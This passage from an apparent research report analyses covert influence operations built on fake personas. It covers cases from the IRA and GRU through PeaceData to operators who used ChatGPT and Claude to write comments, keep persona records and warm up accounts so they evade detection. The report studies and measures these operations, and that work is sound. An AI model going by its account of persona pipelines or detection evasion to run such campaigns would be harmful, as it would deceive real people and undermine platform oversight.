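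The Florida rallies on 20 August show how far such contacts could go. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Agency's staff

- wrote to a real Facebook account called "Florida for Trump", which referred them to a campaign official,
- received suggestions for two more sites from a man or woman whom prosecutors identify as the Trump campaign's chair in a Florida county,
- persuaded many local groups to take part and act as coordinators, and
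- paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

In September, they contacted the Clinton impersonator again and sent money for a trip to a rally in New York. They also spoke by phone with a Florida activist who wanted help with an event in Miami and then wired money for materials. After the election, they organised rallies in New York both for and against Trump on the same day.

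These relationships lasted weeks or months and were mostly practical. The recruits got money, publicity or help with events they already wanted to hold, and the Agency got real Americans on the street. Nothing in the indictment shows that a recruit changed political sides. Recruits only had to trust Skiber enough to accept a few hundred dollars' worth of help from a stranger who shared their politics.

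The personas' English didn't have to be perfect. One persona wrote in an email to Florida groups that purple states would "predestine" the election's winner, but people who wanted a rally evidently overlooked the mistake.

### Invented reporters and editors

In February 2016, Alice Donovan, who called herself "a beginner freelance journalist", sent an article to the left-wing American magazine CounterPunch. The editors rejected it but published five others over the next 20 months. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation later identified Donovan as a GRU persona, according to CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020).

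*Go Ask Alice* (2017), CounterPunch's account of its own dealings with Donovan, identified 28 different stories under her name on more than a dozen websites. One site, WeAreChange, had published more than 20 pieces and tried to pay her, but she always dodged the question. After 20 months on Twitter, she had only 49 followers, many of them bots. Editors were a better route to readers, and they took little persuading. CounterPunch received only 13 emails from her, most of them short notes with an article attached.

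Much of the writing came from other people. The opening of Donovan's article on Montenegro came from a British website and the ending from an American magazine. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) links another of her articles, about the hashtag #BlacksAgainstHillary, to a wider group of fake accounts that were promoting it.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kremlin trolls burned across the Internet as Washington debated options* (2017), the FBI had been tracking Donovan from early on but didn't warn the editors. They learned of the FBI's suspicion in November 2017, when a Washington Post reporter called about a leaked FBI document. They asked Donovan to phone them or send a photograph of a utility bill, and never heard from her again.

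The GRU's other work that year also suggests that intermediaries mattered more than followers. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Potemkin Pages & Personas* examined the GRU's Facebook pages at the request of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The GRU failed for more than a month to interest the public in emails stolen from Clinton's campaign, according to CyberScoop's *Russia’s GRU propped up fake media personas, mostly failed at social media*. Its officers had more success in private as Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. Under that name, they sent stolen documents to a candidate for Congress who had asked for them, a state lobbyist, a reporter and WikiLeaks. Because people wanted the documents, the officers didn't need to spend months befriending them. WikiLeaks released more than 20,000 Democratic Party emails in July, just a month after its first recorded message to Guccifer.

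PeaceData was a website that posed as an independent left-wing news outlet, with invented editors whose faces came from an image generator. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) counted just 13 Facebook accounts and two pages, making it the smallest operation linked to the Internet Research Agency that anyone had yet exposed. The operators copied articles from other sites and hired real freelancers, many of them beginners, by offering money and a byline.

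In July 2020, Jack Delaney, who had lost his restaurant job in the pandemic, received a message from Alex Lacusta, an "associate editor" at Peace Data. Delaney wrote in CounterPunch (2020) that he looked up the editors on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn while they discussed terms. The operators had built matching profiles, so he found what he would have expected of a real outlet. He wrote three articles for $100 each. Another freelancer had just submitted his tenth piece when the operation collapsed, according to Slate's *Peace Data, an apparent Russian disinformation outlet, tried to recruit me*.

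Reuters interviewed six of the writers for a story that the Dhaka Tribune republished as *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign by promise of easy* (2020). None of them knew that Russia was behind the site. They said they were paid promptly, up to $250 an article. Laura Walters, who wrote about Chinese influence in New Zealand, received a warm email thanking her for exposing how countries "like China (or Russia)" meddle in democracies. Some writers noticed no political direction, but one said the editors kept asking for more of a particular slant.

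In return, the operators got fluent English and authors whose identities were real. PeaceData published more than 500 articles in English between February and August 2020. Even at $250 each, these would have cost about $125,000, roughly a tenth of the monthly budget that prosecutors attributed to the Agency's wider programme in 2016. The actual cost must have been much lower because many of the articles were copies.

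Hardly anyone read PeaceData's articles. Its English Facebook page had 198 likes, and most of the page's posts drew fewer than ten reactions. Lacusta offered all three of Delaney's articles to CounterPunch, which this time declined. Popular Resistance, which had carried one of Donovan's pieces in 2017, published five PeaceData articles. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the operation's greatest success was recruiting its own writers.

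Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* (2019) traces 11 personas in Endless Mayfly, an Iran-aligned network, along with 135 fake articles and 72 imitation websites. Most of the personas had little more than a Twitter biography and a narrow set of topics. One promoted his own article more than 270 times in two days. The personas began sending private messages to journalists only in the last phase of the campaign, after December 2017.

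In November 2018, a persona called Mona A. Rahman sent a direct message to Ali Al-Ahmed, a Saudi expert in Washington. After some polite conversation in Arabic, she gave him a link to a fake Harvard article accusing an Israeli minister of spying for Russia. Hackers posing as journalists had recently targeted Al-Ahmed, so he looked closely and noticed bad grammar, the wrong web address and a Persian letter in Mona's Arabic. Another persona, Bina Melamed, pitched the same article to reporters at the Jerusalem Post. One of them called Bina a "fake troll", and Bina responded by publishing their private messages.

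The network got some false stories into the news, though Citizen Lab couldn't determine whether they changed public opinion. The approaches to Al-Ahmed and the Jerusalem Post failed because the operators asked for a favour almost immediately, before the recipients had reason to trust them enough to accept a link without checking it.

### Marcella Flores

A clear example of months spent winning one person's trust comes from espionage. In July 2021, the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers aligned with Iran had invented Marcella Flores, supposedly an aerobics instructor in Liverpool, and used her to reach an employee of an aerospace defence contractor's subsidiary. The Flores account and the employee were connected on social media by 2019. From at least November 2020, the hackers posed as Flores to send the employee friendly emails, photographs and a short video. In June 2021,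 they sent a link to what looked like a diet survey, which led to software designed to steal information from the employee's computer.

Facebook removed the persona the following month. Its investigators had separately found similar personas that posed as recruiters, journalists and charity workers to target people in the defence industry. The investigators reported that some of the hackers' malicious software came from a company in Tehran with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

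The Flores case shows that an operator can keep a fake acquaintance going for many months on small talk. It doesn't show that the operator could have changed the employee's politics. Opening a file from a friend takes a moment and seems harmless, whereas giving up a political opinion may mean disagreeing with family and colleagues. An influence operation that needs a small favour, such as an introduction or a shared link, is closer to what the Flores operator attempted than one that needs to change someone's political views.

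### Why there were so few relationships

People could build close relationships through fake identities without AI, but only with a few targets at a time. The most obvious reason is the labour required. At the Russian wages in Musser's cost estimates, an employee working full-time on one target for eight months would cost between $2,700 and $12,200, which is a small price for access to a defence contractor. Doing the same for a thousand town councillors would take a thousand employees and cost between $2.7 million and $12.2 million, though most targets would need far less than full-time attention.

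The Agency seems to have had enough labour for many more relationships than it chose to pursue. The 80 people on its American project could have kept up 3,200 correspondences at 40 friendships each, the number that Cyber Front Z's pace would allow. That is about 30 times the number of people on the Agency's list. The comparison may overstate the gap, because the list may have left out casual contacts and replying to a real person takes longer than posting a comment. But employees also had good reason to spend their time on posts, since managers tracked likes, comments and audience size, and one reviewer criticised an employee for writing too few posts against Clinton.

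If managers had their personas address crowds because talking to individuals took too long, a model that made conversation faster would change that choice. But if they simply valued crowds more, they might only use the model to write more posts.

The operators were also limited by their English. Hours before publishing Guccifer 2.0's first post, GRU officers searched online for English phrases such as "think twice about" and "company's competence", then used them in the post. Donovan's operators plagiarized whole paragraphs, while PeaceData's operators hired native speakers. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that Lacusta quoted from the articles he posted to Facebook groups so that he would have less to write in English.

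Operators could copy articles, but they had to write their own replies to specific questions, such as where a persona had trained. They therefore needed staff who could write convincing English on demand, and preferably speak it. A PeaceData "editor" who answered Reuters by email refused a phone or video call. Hiring freelancers solved the language problem on the website but, as Nimmo and colleagues point out, created witnesses who could describe how the operation worked.

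Staff also worked set hours and changed jobs. Lacusta tweeted only from Monday to Friday, within a shift of roughly eight hours. For six of the Agency's employees, the U.S. Department of Justice gives both the first and last known months of employment. By those dates, four of the six, including the head of the American project and her deputy, stayed 14 months or less, though they may have stayed longer. The persona Jenna Abrams lasted about three years. A new employee can take over a public character by reading its old posts, but a private friendship also depends on what the two people have told each other.

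The Agency partly solved this problem with a list of more than 100 Americans, which gave their contact details, a summary of their political views and the tasks its personas had asked them to perform. A replacement could use those notes to ask for help with another rally, but he would have had to read months of his predecessor's messages to pass as an old friend.

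## What platform takedown data show

The Agency's list of more than 100 Americans became public through a criminal indictment. Social media companies publish takedown reports, which count the fake accounts they removed. Many also give the number of followers and the country the operators worked from. These reports describe public posting in some detail but contain very little about private contact.

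### How a network gets into the data

The "International Burke Institute" posed as an academic institution in Israel. It published an index that supposedly measured how independent each state was, and its Instagram videos showed fictitious analysts and investigative journalists talking to the camera. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the lead came from OpenAI. Meta's staff reviewed the information, found links to people in Russia and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. Meta reported that the Pages had about 200 followers, the Instagram accounts had about another 200, and the operation had spent $6,400 on advertising, some of it paid in Guatemalan quetzales.

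Most entries come about in a similar way, though the platform's own staff may also supply the lead. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a lead on two Hungarian-language websites, and DFRLab with leads on Bulgarian and Romanian ones. TikTok labels each network's detection source as internal or external. It lists a network in the quarter when it finishes the investigation, removal and final review, which may be some time after the accounts were active.

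These reports could easily miss a persona like Beth because they list networks. A platform that caught a single account would probably remove it as an ordinary fake and count it in a total such as the 86 million fake accounts that TikTok removed in the first three months of 2026, a figure cited by Antipov (2026) in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* ("A million banned bots a day, and no use").

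### Who still publishes, and what

Meta published threat reports every quarter until May 2025. In August 2025 it announced a change of format, and it published the next report in December. It now reports twice a year, most recently in March and August 2026. The "H2 2026" report mainly covers the first half of the year, so a report's label may not match the period it covers.

That report gives account numbers for 12 networks. Together, the networks had 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts, 163 Pages and five groups. One Israeli company that ran influence campaigns for clients had 1,259 of the accounts, almost three-quarters.

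A running total is harder to find. Meta had removed more than 200 networks since 2017, two-thirds of which targeted the operators' own countries, according to *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics* (Peterson, 2022). In late 2024, Social Media Today quoted Meta's count for the leading sources of foreign interference: 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China. The August 2026 report counts countries rather than networks, listing 81 where networks originated and at least 135 that they targeted. An outside tally, the *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard*, lists 214 operations up to the end of 2025, which is probably too low because Meta had already passed 200 by 2022.

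**Google** still publishes takedown data every quarter, in a series called the *TAG Bulletin*, after its Threat Analysis Group, until it was renamed in 2026. The entries for the second quarter of 2026 add up to about 18,500 YouTube channels. One Chinese network accounts for 9,173 of them, while about half of the 150 or so entries involve 30 channels or fewer. Each entry gives the language and political slant of the content, and often a country, but no follower counts.

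The total was almost the same in the third quarter of 2025, at 18,532 channels, but PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* attributes most of those to Russia, a change that the totals alone don't show.

TikTok introduced a separate report on covert operations in May 2024 (*Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts*). NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, considers platforms' reporting inconsistent but praises TikTok's for its detail. The company that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026 now reports separately. It removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the second quarter (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*), but that figure covers fake accounts of every kind.

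When X was still called Twitter, it gave Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory data on the pro-Western network it removed in 2022, and they calculated that the network's tweets averaged 0.02 retweets each. The company's 2026 announcements gave outsiders much less data. In October, it said it had suspended 13,000 accounts connected to Iran, China and Russia but did not say how many were connected to each country (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*).

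| Platform | How often it reports | Recent figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Twice a year | 12 networks with 1,713 accounts | Accounts, Pages, groups, followers and, for some networks, advertising |
| Google | Quarterly | About 18,500 YouTube channels in three months | Channels, blogs, advertising accounts and blocked websites |
| TikTok | By quarter, in a dedicated report | One network of six accounts with almost 493,000 followers | Accounts, followers and source of the lead |
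| X | Occasional announcements | 13,000 accounts in October 2026 | Accounts |

These figures can't be added together or ranked. A network that uploads spam needs many more channels than one that runs a few fake news outlets, so Google's total, which is more than ten times Meta's, doesn't show that YouTube's problem is ten times as large. During elections, TikTok uses other units, including videos that break its election rules, whether or not they belong to a network. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026), the platform removed 45,000 such videos before Israel's vote in October, as well as 1,431 accounts impersonating candidates and officials.

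### The 200,000 bots and the data centres

In August 2026, X said it had found a farm of about 200,000 bot accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted against AI data centres in the United States, for example by blaming the centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI had already banned a Chinese-origin group working on the same subject, according to its *June 2026 Threat Report*.

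Of the 200,000 accounts in the Chinese bot farm that X says it took down, one in a thousand posted about data centres. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes the farm as "posting anti-AI data center content", which makes it sound as though all the accounts did.

If each account posted five times a day, the 200 accounts would produce 1,000 posts about data centres daily, and 200,000 accounts would produce a million. Two Six Technologies, an American company that studies such accounts, found that a typical pro-Russian or pro-Chinese account on X gets one engagement, such as a like or a share, for every three to 50 posts. At that rate, the smaller group would get between 20 and 330 engagements a day, and the larger one between 20,000 and 330,000. The smaller group would hardly be noticed in a national argument about electricity, though the larger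 one might be.

X didn't publish the real figures. According to TechRadar, X also gave no details about the operators, their connection to China or what the other accounts were doing. The content of the posts reveals little about who was behind them, because many of the concerns they raised are real and shared by many Americans.

The larger number may still matter, because an operator with 200,000 accounts could move some to a new subject whenever a client wanted. In its chapter on fraud, Meta's August report describes a similar stockpile of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that they would look established when used. Neither company says how many of these accounts could pass for a person in conversation.

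Removing accounts in bulk doesn't end a campaign either. Two weeks after X announced its 13,000 suspensions, the research company Graphika reported that Spamouflage accounts on X were posing as American voters. One appeared to have replaced an account that was no longer on X, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

### AI in every network

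In its August report, Meta says its staff identified some form of generative AI use in every coordinated network the report describes. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* reports the broader claim that Meta finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts.

An operation counts as AI-enabled even if it only uses a generated profile picture. By that standard, PeaceData, whose fake editors had computer-generated profile pictures, already qualified in 2020. The claim therefore establishes that AI tools are now routine, but provides little information about how a given network uses them.

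The case studies are more informative. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write articles for its fake news sites, which is the content pipeline level of AI use. The Israeli company went further by connecting its accounts to an AI service that wrote comments to fit the posts they appeared under. Most of this effort went into comments on the company's own main accounts, to make them look popular and increase their reach. This was automated conversation of a sort, but mainly between accounts the company controlled.

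The Burke Institute's staff look more like Beth. Meta calls them "full-stack synthetic personas" because the operators used AI to generate their photographs, videos, biographies and research. The same invented face appeared across several kinds of media, which used to take a lot of manual work. But none of the 12 case studies describes a persona that remembered a real user or kept up a correspondence with one. Meta adds that it hasn't yet seen hostile operators use AI agents extensively at scale.

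This is only weak evidence that persistent AI personas are rare. Meta counts the AI use that its staff can identify, and a well-written private message may contain nothing to identify. The company also argues that its methods still work, since it found these networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections. That argument is partly circular, because a network that behaved normally enough to avoid those methods would not be in the report.

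Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that Meta considers the most persistent on its platforms, is the best evidence that operators still prefer volume. Its operators run many simple advertisements and, according to Meta, put output ahead of "persona building". Meta usually blocks the advertisements before anyone sees them. The organisations behind Doppelganger have recently added smaller campaigns. One targeted Armenians in Germany using Ani, a probably AI-generated persona presented as a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan.

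### Three years of suspicious accounts on X

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It doesn't start from the accounts that X removed, so it avoids one bias of takedown data. Some caution is warranted because the company sells this kind of analysis and offers its full methodology only on request.

The number of posts fell by half between 2024 and 2026, though it should have risen if AI had simply made propaganda cheaper. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person does when sleeping. The typical pro-Russian account used six languages, up from two, and the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled.

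Two Six Technologies thinks operators are probably using AI to improve their posts, and that bot detection has pushed them to behave more like people. The numbers fit that explanation, but account removals could also explain them. If X removed the fastest and crudest bots, the remaining accounts would look more human on average even if no operator had changed anything.

The company identified the accounts using expert judgement and machine learning, both with and without labelled examples. On average, 86 per cent of the accounts the models flagged were correct (precision), and the models caught 83 per cent of the accounts they should have flagged (recall). These errors nearly cancel out in the total. If the models flag 8,000 accounts, about 6,880 are correct, and the true number is 6,880 / 0.83, or about 8,290. But recall can be measured only on the kinds of accounts that somebody already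 knew how to recognise. If newer personas are harder to recognise, the real total could have grown while the count stayed flat.

The study also deliberately excludes accounts like Beth. It counts only accounts that at least sometimes share content that is anti-Ukrainian or openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese. Two Six Technologies leaves out disposable accounts that push a single story and "deep cover" accounts that post only about another country's politics, such as a bot that complains only about American electricity bills. These exclusions may partly explain why the company found no more than 11,000 pro-Chinese accounts on a platform that later reported a suspected Chinese farm of 200,000.

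The accounts that do qualify often last for years, but their personas don't, because operators repurpose old accounts for new campaigns. One account created in 2024 identified itself with the United States, then shared a video attacking Armenia's prime minister during that country's elections. Beth couldn't make that switch without puzzling Maria. An account's creation date is therefore weak evidence of how long its persona has lasted.

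Most of these accounts had almost no audience. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers each. They averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post, some from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72 per cent of their posts were original, compared with 10 per cent for the whole group. The remaining thousands of accounts mostly shared what others had written, so they had little need for a persona.

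### Followers per account

Dividing followers by accounts is a common first step in reading a takedown, and the result varies widely across five recent networks. The Philippine example comes from the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down covert influence networks targeting Philippines midterm elections*.

| Network | Accounts | Followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, on TikTok | 6 | 493,000 | 82,000 |
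| Iran, on Instagram, aimed at Americans | 31 | 79,400 | 2,560 |
| Israeli company, on Instagram | 1,044 | 248,000 | 240 |
| Philippines, on TikTok | 124 | 10,000 | 80 |
| Burke Institute, on Instagram | 8 | 200 | 25 |

The Iranian network did about 100 times better than the Burke Institute on this measure. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. Readers might naturally conclude that each persona won over some 2,500 Americans.

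However, the characters mainly served to run meme accounts, and Axios reports that those accounts had the 79,400 followers. Someone who liked the jokes might never have noticed the supposed student behind them. The average also doesn't show how the followers were distributed, and one successful meme page could have had most of them. Meta told Axios that the campaign's reach was "moderate" and its engagement limited.

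The operators sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing to work together on content, but none of these approaches succeeded. Meta's case study doesn't mention these messages, only that the operators tagged journalists and politicians in public posts. The messages became known because the company discussed them with Axios.

Followers may also predate the operation. Antipov explains that the Kazakh operators took over pages that were already popular and then posted criticism of American foreign policy, so most of the pages' 493,000 followers had probably followed them for other content. Graphika found an account on X with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture while posting pro-Chinese content. Graphika couldn't determine whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold or otherwise lost control of it.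 Some followers are fake. According to Hutchinson, TikTok's American company removed 781.4 million fake followers in a single quarter.

The ratio can also make a network look weaker than it was. Most of the Israeli company's accounts seem to have existed to comment on the main ones, so nobody had much reason to follow them.

The mismatch is greatest for an operation that builds relationships. The hypothetical campaign over the Ohio hospital levy used about 850 personas to stay in touch with 6,000 people. If each person followed one persona, the campaign would average about seven followers per account. In a takedown report, it would look like a bigger failure than the Burke Institute, despite its 6,000 continuing correspondences. If Maria and the others wrote to Beth without following her, the figure would be zero.

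### What a platform would have to publish

Takedown totals don't show what share of influence operations platforms catch, because nobody knows how many operations exist. If a platform removes 10 networks in one half of the year and 20 in the next, it may have caught a larger share of them, or the number of networks may have doubled. Hutchinson offers the same two explanations for the rise in TikTok's removals of fake accounts.

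Outsiders can partly solve this problem by creating fake activity themselves, so that they know how much there was. NATO StratCom COE ordered fake comments on advertisements and measured how many arrived. TikTok blocked all of them, while X let through about 25 per cent and YouTube 21 per cent. On Instagram, 340 per cent of the expected number appeared within 72 hours. These tests measure resistance to bought comments, which are much cruder than a persona that befriends someone over two months, but researchers could design similar tests for personas with volunteers who know they are being tested.

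Antipov notes that even TikTok's detailed reports omit how many people saw a network's posts, how long the network went unnoticed and how far its material spread. Publishing those figures would help researchers place an operation on the Breakout Scale. A platform would also have to count exchanges between the network's personas and real people to show whether the network built relationships. The example below uses invented numbers for a small network that includes Beth.

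| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Real users who exchanged messages with a persona on at least five separate days | 40 |
| Median time from first message to last | 9 weeks |
| Share of first messages that got a reply | 10% |
| Share of all messages that the real users wrote | 45% |
| Who the users were | 34 ordinary group members, 5 group moderators, 1 adviser to a state senator |
| What they did at a persona's request | 6 shared a link, 1 made an introduction |
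| Who wrote the persona's messages | Probably a model, with some human editing |

The first four fields would distinguish correspondence from mass messaging. If Beth wrote to 400 people and 360 ignored her, that would show in the reply rate but not in the follower count. The last field is the hardest to fill in, since a platform sees the message but not the software that produced it. An AI developer might be able to provide that information if the operator used its model, as OpenAI provided the lead on the Burke Institute.

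Publishing details of private messages raises privacy concerns, especially in a small network where people could recognise themselves. Platforms could reduce the risk by combining several networks and leaving out small categories, such as the single adviser. They could fill in most of these fields without publishing or even reading the messages. A platform that encrypts conversations can generally still see which accounts exchanged messages and when. The platform would lose track of Maria if Beth persuaded her to continue by email, so the counts would be minimums.

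After removing terrorist networks in Pakistan, Meta identified younger users who had followed or interacted with the accounts and sent warnings to about 130,000 of them. Since Meta can find those users, it could also count the people who corresponded with a fake persona, such as an invented nurse.

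## How AI developers have seen persona networks use their models

If Beth runs on a commercial model, the company that provides it may see the whole prompt, including the description of a tired night nurse, the note about the hip and the instruction to bring up the levy. Since 2024, OpenAI has published cases of influence operators using its models, and Anthropic has done the same since 2025. In an early case, reported in May 2024, the Israeli marketing firm Stoic used OpenAI's models to write comments and invent biographies for fake accounts (Michigan Public, 2024).

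### Office work and propaganda

Operators use chatbots for internal paperwork as well as for writing posts. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a probably Chinese network, which OpenAI named Sneer Review, whose staff had ChatGPT draft a performance review. The review described the steps of running the operation, starting with logging in to each account to check its activity. OpenAI found that these steps closely matched what the network did online. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user in Pakistan who pasted in instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day.

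A developer can also search the public internet for text that its model wrote. OpenAI searched for seven tweets that a single prompt had produced for a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, and found six of them, each on a different X account. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI therefore thinks the size of the audience mattered more than the writing.

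Private messages don't turn up in such searches. The operators of VAGue Focus, another probably Chinese operation, had ChatGPT translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone received it. The developer can see more once a target answers, because the operator has to give the model the answer before it can write the next message. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who pasted in messages from their targets and asked ChatGPT to reply as an invented character. A developer can therefore more easily notice a two-month correspondence with Maria than learn how many people read Beth's public posts.

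A developer can't see what an operator does with another company's model. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead. OpenAI learned this only because the user asked ChatGPT at the end of the month to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports the user asked it to edit mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with Chinese open-weight models.

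### A hundred personas for hire

The published case closest to a network of Beths is the one that Anthropic exposed in April 2025. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X, apparently for paying clients in several countries. According to Anthropic and to The Hacker News (2025), which quotes its investigators, the work went roughly like this:

1. The operator kept a record of each persona in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The record covered the persona's attributes, its past engagement and the themes it had to promote.
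2. Claude considered a post by another user and chose whether the persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it, in line with the client's political aims.
3. If the persona was to comment, Claude wrote the comment in its voice and native language. Claude also wrote prompts for two image generators and evaluated the pictures.
4. The operator updated the records as the personas acted, which helped keep each one consistent across platforms.

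If Beth had belonged to this network, her record might have described her as a nurse who opposes the levy and has commented on 14 posts about hospitals. When a councillor posted in favour of the levy, Claude might have written a weary joke about administrators for Beth to post and directed another account to like it.

The same system served clients with little in common. The Hacker News lists at least four campaigns. Their themes included the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, energy security for European readers, cultural identity for Iranians, and support for politicians in Kenya. The operator also told the personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm.

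These accounts fit the definition of a persistent AI persona better than anything in the takedown data, because a model supplied the words and many of the choices, and a stored record kept the character consistent. But that record was a history of engagement, which mainly covers what the persona has done. A persona would need notes about Maria to remember that her mother had a hip replaced, and neither Anthropic nor The Hacker News mentions notes of that kind.

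There is little evidence that the operation had an effect. Anthropic reports that it engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this means only that a persona did something to a real user's post, such as liking it, whether or not the user answered. If the number was 30,000, each persona engaged with about 300 accounts. At Beth's rate of 20 messages a day, a persona could message 300 strangers once each in 15 days, and it could like their posts even faster.

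Nothing the network posted went viral, but the operator wasn't trying for that and preferred moderate opinions and a long-term presence. Anthropic concluded that investigators need ways to measure "relationship building and community integration" alongside the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes that passage to support its own proposal. The proposal makes sense, but the number of accounts contacted can't show whether this operation built any relationships.

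Even so, the case shows that much of what Schroeder and colleagues described nine months later was already for sale. The network had lasting identities, shared objectives, a presence on two platforms and some ability to respond to what people posted. It is less clear how much supervision the network needed. Anthropic describes such systems as semi-autonomous, which could mean anything from a daily check to a person approving every comment.

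Anthropic banned the operator. OpenAI later linked the network to an actor it had disrupted in 2024 under the name A2Z, so Anthropic's ban may not have been the operator's first.

### Bigger networks with less character

Anthropic published nine more influence cases in September 2026. Several involved more accounts than the 2025 operation, but the accounts had less personality. A set of instructions or a piece of software was usually what lasted from one session to the next.

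LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites with a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the output. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different countries. LKM produced roughly 17 times as many articles as PeaceData, which relied on copying and hired freelancers and published just over 500 in English in about six months of 2020. But LKM doesn't seem to have found many more readers, since most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

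The sites credited their articles to invented reporters. The 250 commenters are more like personas, because a reporter on a fake news site never has to answer questions. Many of the commenters had AI-generated faces, but Anthropic says Claude was mainly used to write and rewrite articles, so a model may not have been running the commenters.

The Malaysian election platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build much of the system, including a tool that combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also had each account imitate an ordinary user for a warm-up period before using it for political work.

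A warm-up gives an account a history, which helps it pass a platform's checks, but doesn't connect it to other accounts. Beth could spend her first month posting about night shifts and still not know Maria. The Malaysian accounts seem to have been more useful for inflating numbers than for talking to voters. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, or about 1,000 for every fake account in the network. One of the operators' dashboards showed millions of views and likes for a senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify this, and the company selling the service had an incentive to report large numbers. Anthropic rated the platform Category Two because it found no sign that real communities had picked up the material.

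In the UAE-linked case, the operator, whom Anthropic connected to government officials, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. In hundreds of sessions, the operator gave Claude a doctrine file that set the same mission, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. Claude also had a lasting character called Deadshot, which was an assistant on the operator's private system and not one of the influencers. The public side of the campaign was cruder, with X accounts posting near-identical graphics about Sudan under a single hashtag on 4 June 2026.

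The operator also had Claude write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview treats the testimony as delivered in a live session, while the case study says the company can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. If the overview is right, the operation's biggest success didn't depend on its 300 accounts. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Three, for activity on several platforms.

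The Kenyan operation needed hardly any invented characters. One operator had Claude produce tweets in batches of 50, many praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator chose the messages in advance and asked Claude to make them sound spontaneous. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found the political tweets only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, which put them in Category One.

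### Comment sections with one author

Sneer Review, one of OpenAI's cases, is an example of synthetic consensus. The operation posted a TikTok video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators had ChatGPT write 220 shocked comments in English and Urdu. TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, and nearly all of them may have come from the network. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three, if its likes and views were real.

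Crowding out real people is much harder where many of them are already commenting. Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company, used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments of up to ten words in support of President Marcos. It posted several hundred under one television network's Facebook post, which had about 23,000 comments in total. None of the comments OpenAI found had more than nine likes, shares or replies, and most had none. The TikTok accounts that posted some of the comments followed nobody and had at most ten followers.

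When these operations did invent characters, they often neglected them. STORM-2035, which is probably Iranian, posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. One account that normally wrote in English about Scottish independence posted in Spanish about Gaza, probably by mistake. The slip suggests that someone was copying tweets from a batch by hand, since software that supplied each persona's description with every request would make this less likely. A Chinese network that OpenAI calls Uncle Spam invented American veterans and argued for both sides of the debate on tariffs. Both networks got almost no response.

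The operators of a campaign called Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and attacked the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone for its coverage of him. They posted their comments under the magazine's posts about music. The comments reached real people, though not always as intended, and one apparently genuine user replied "eh????".

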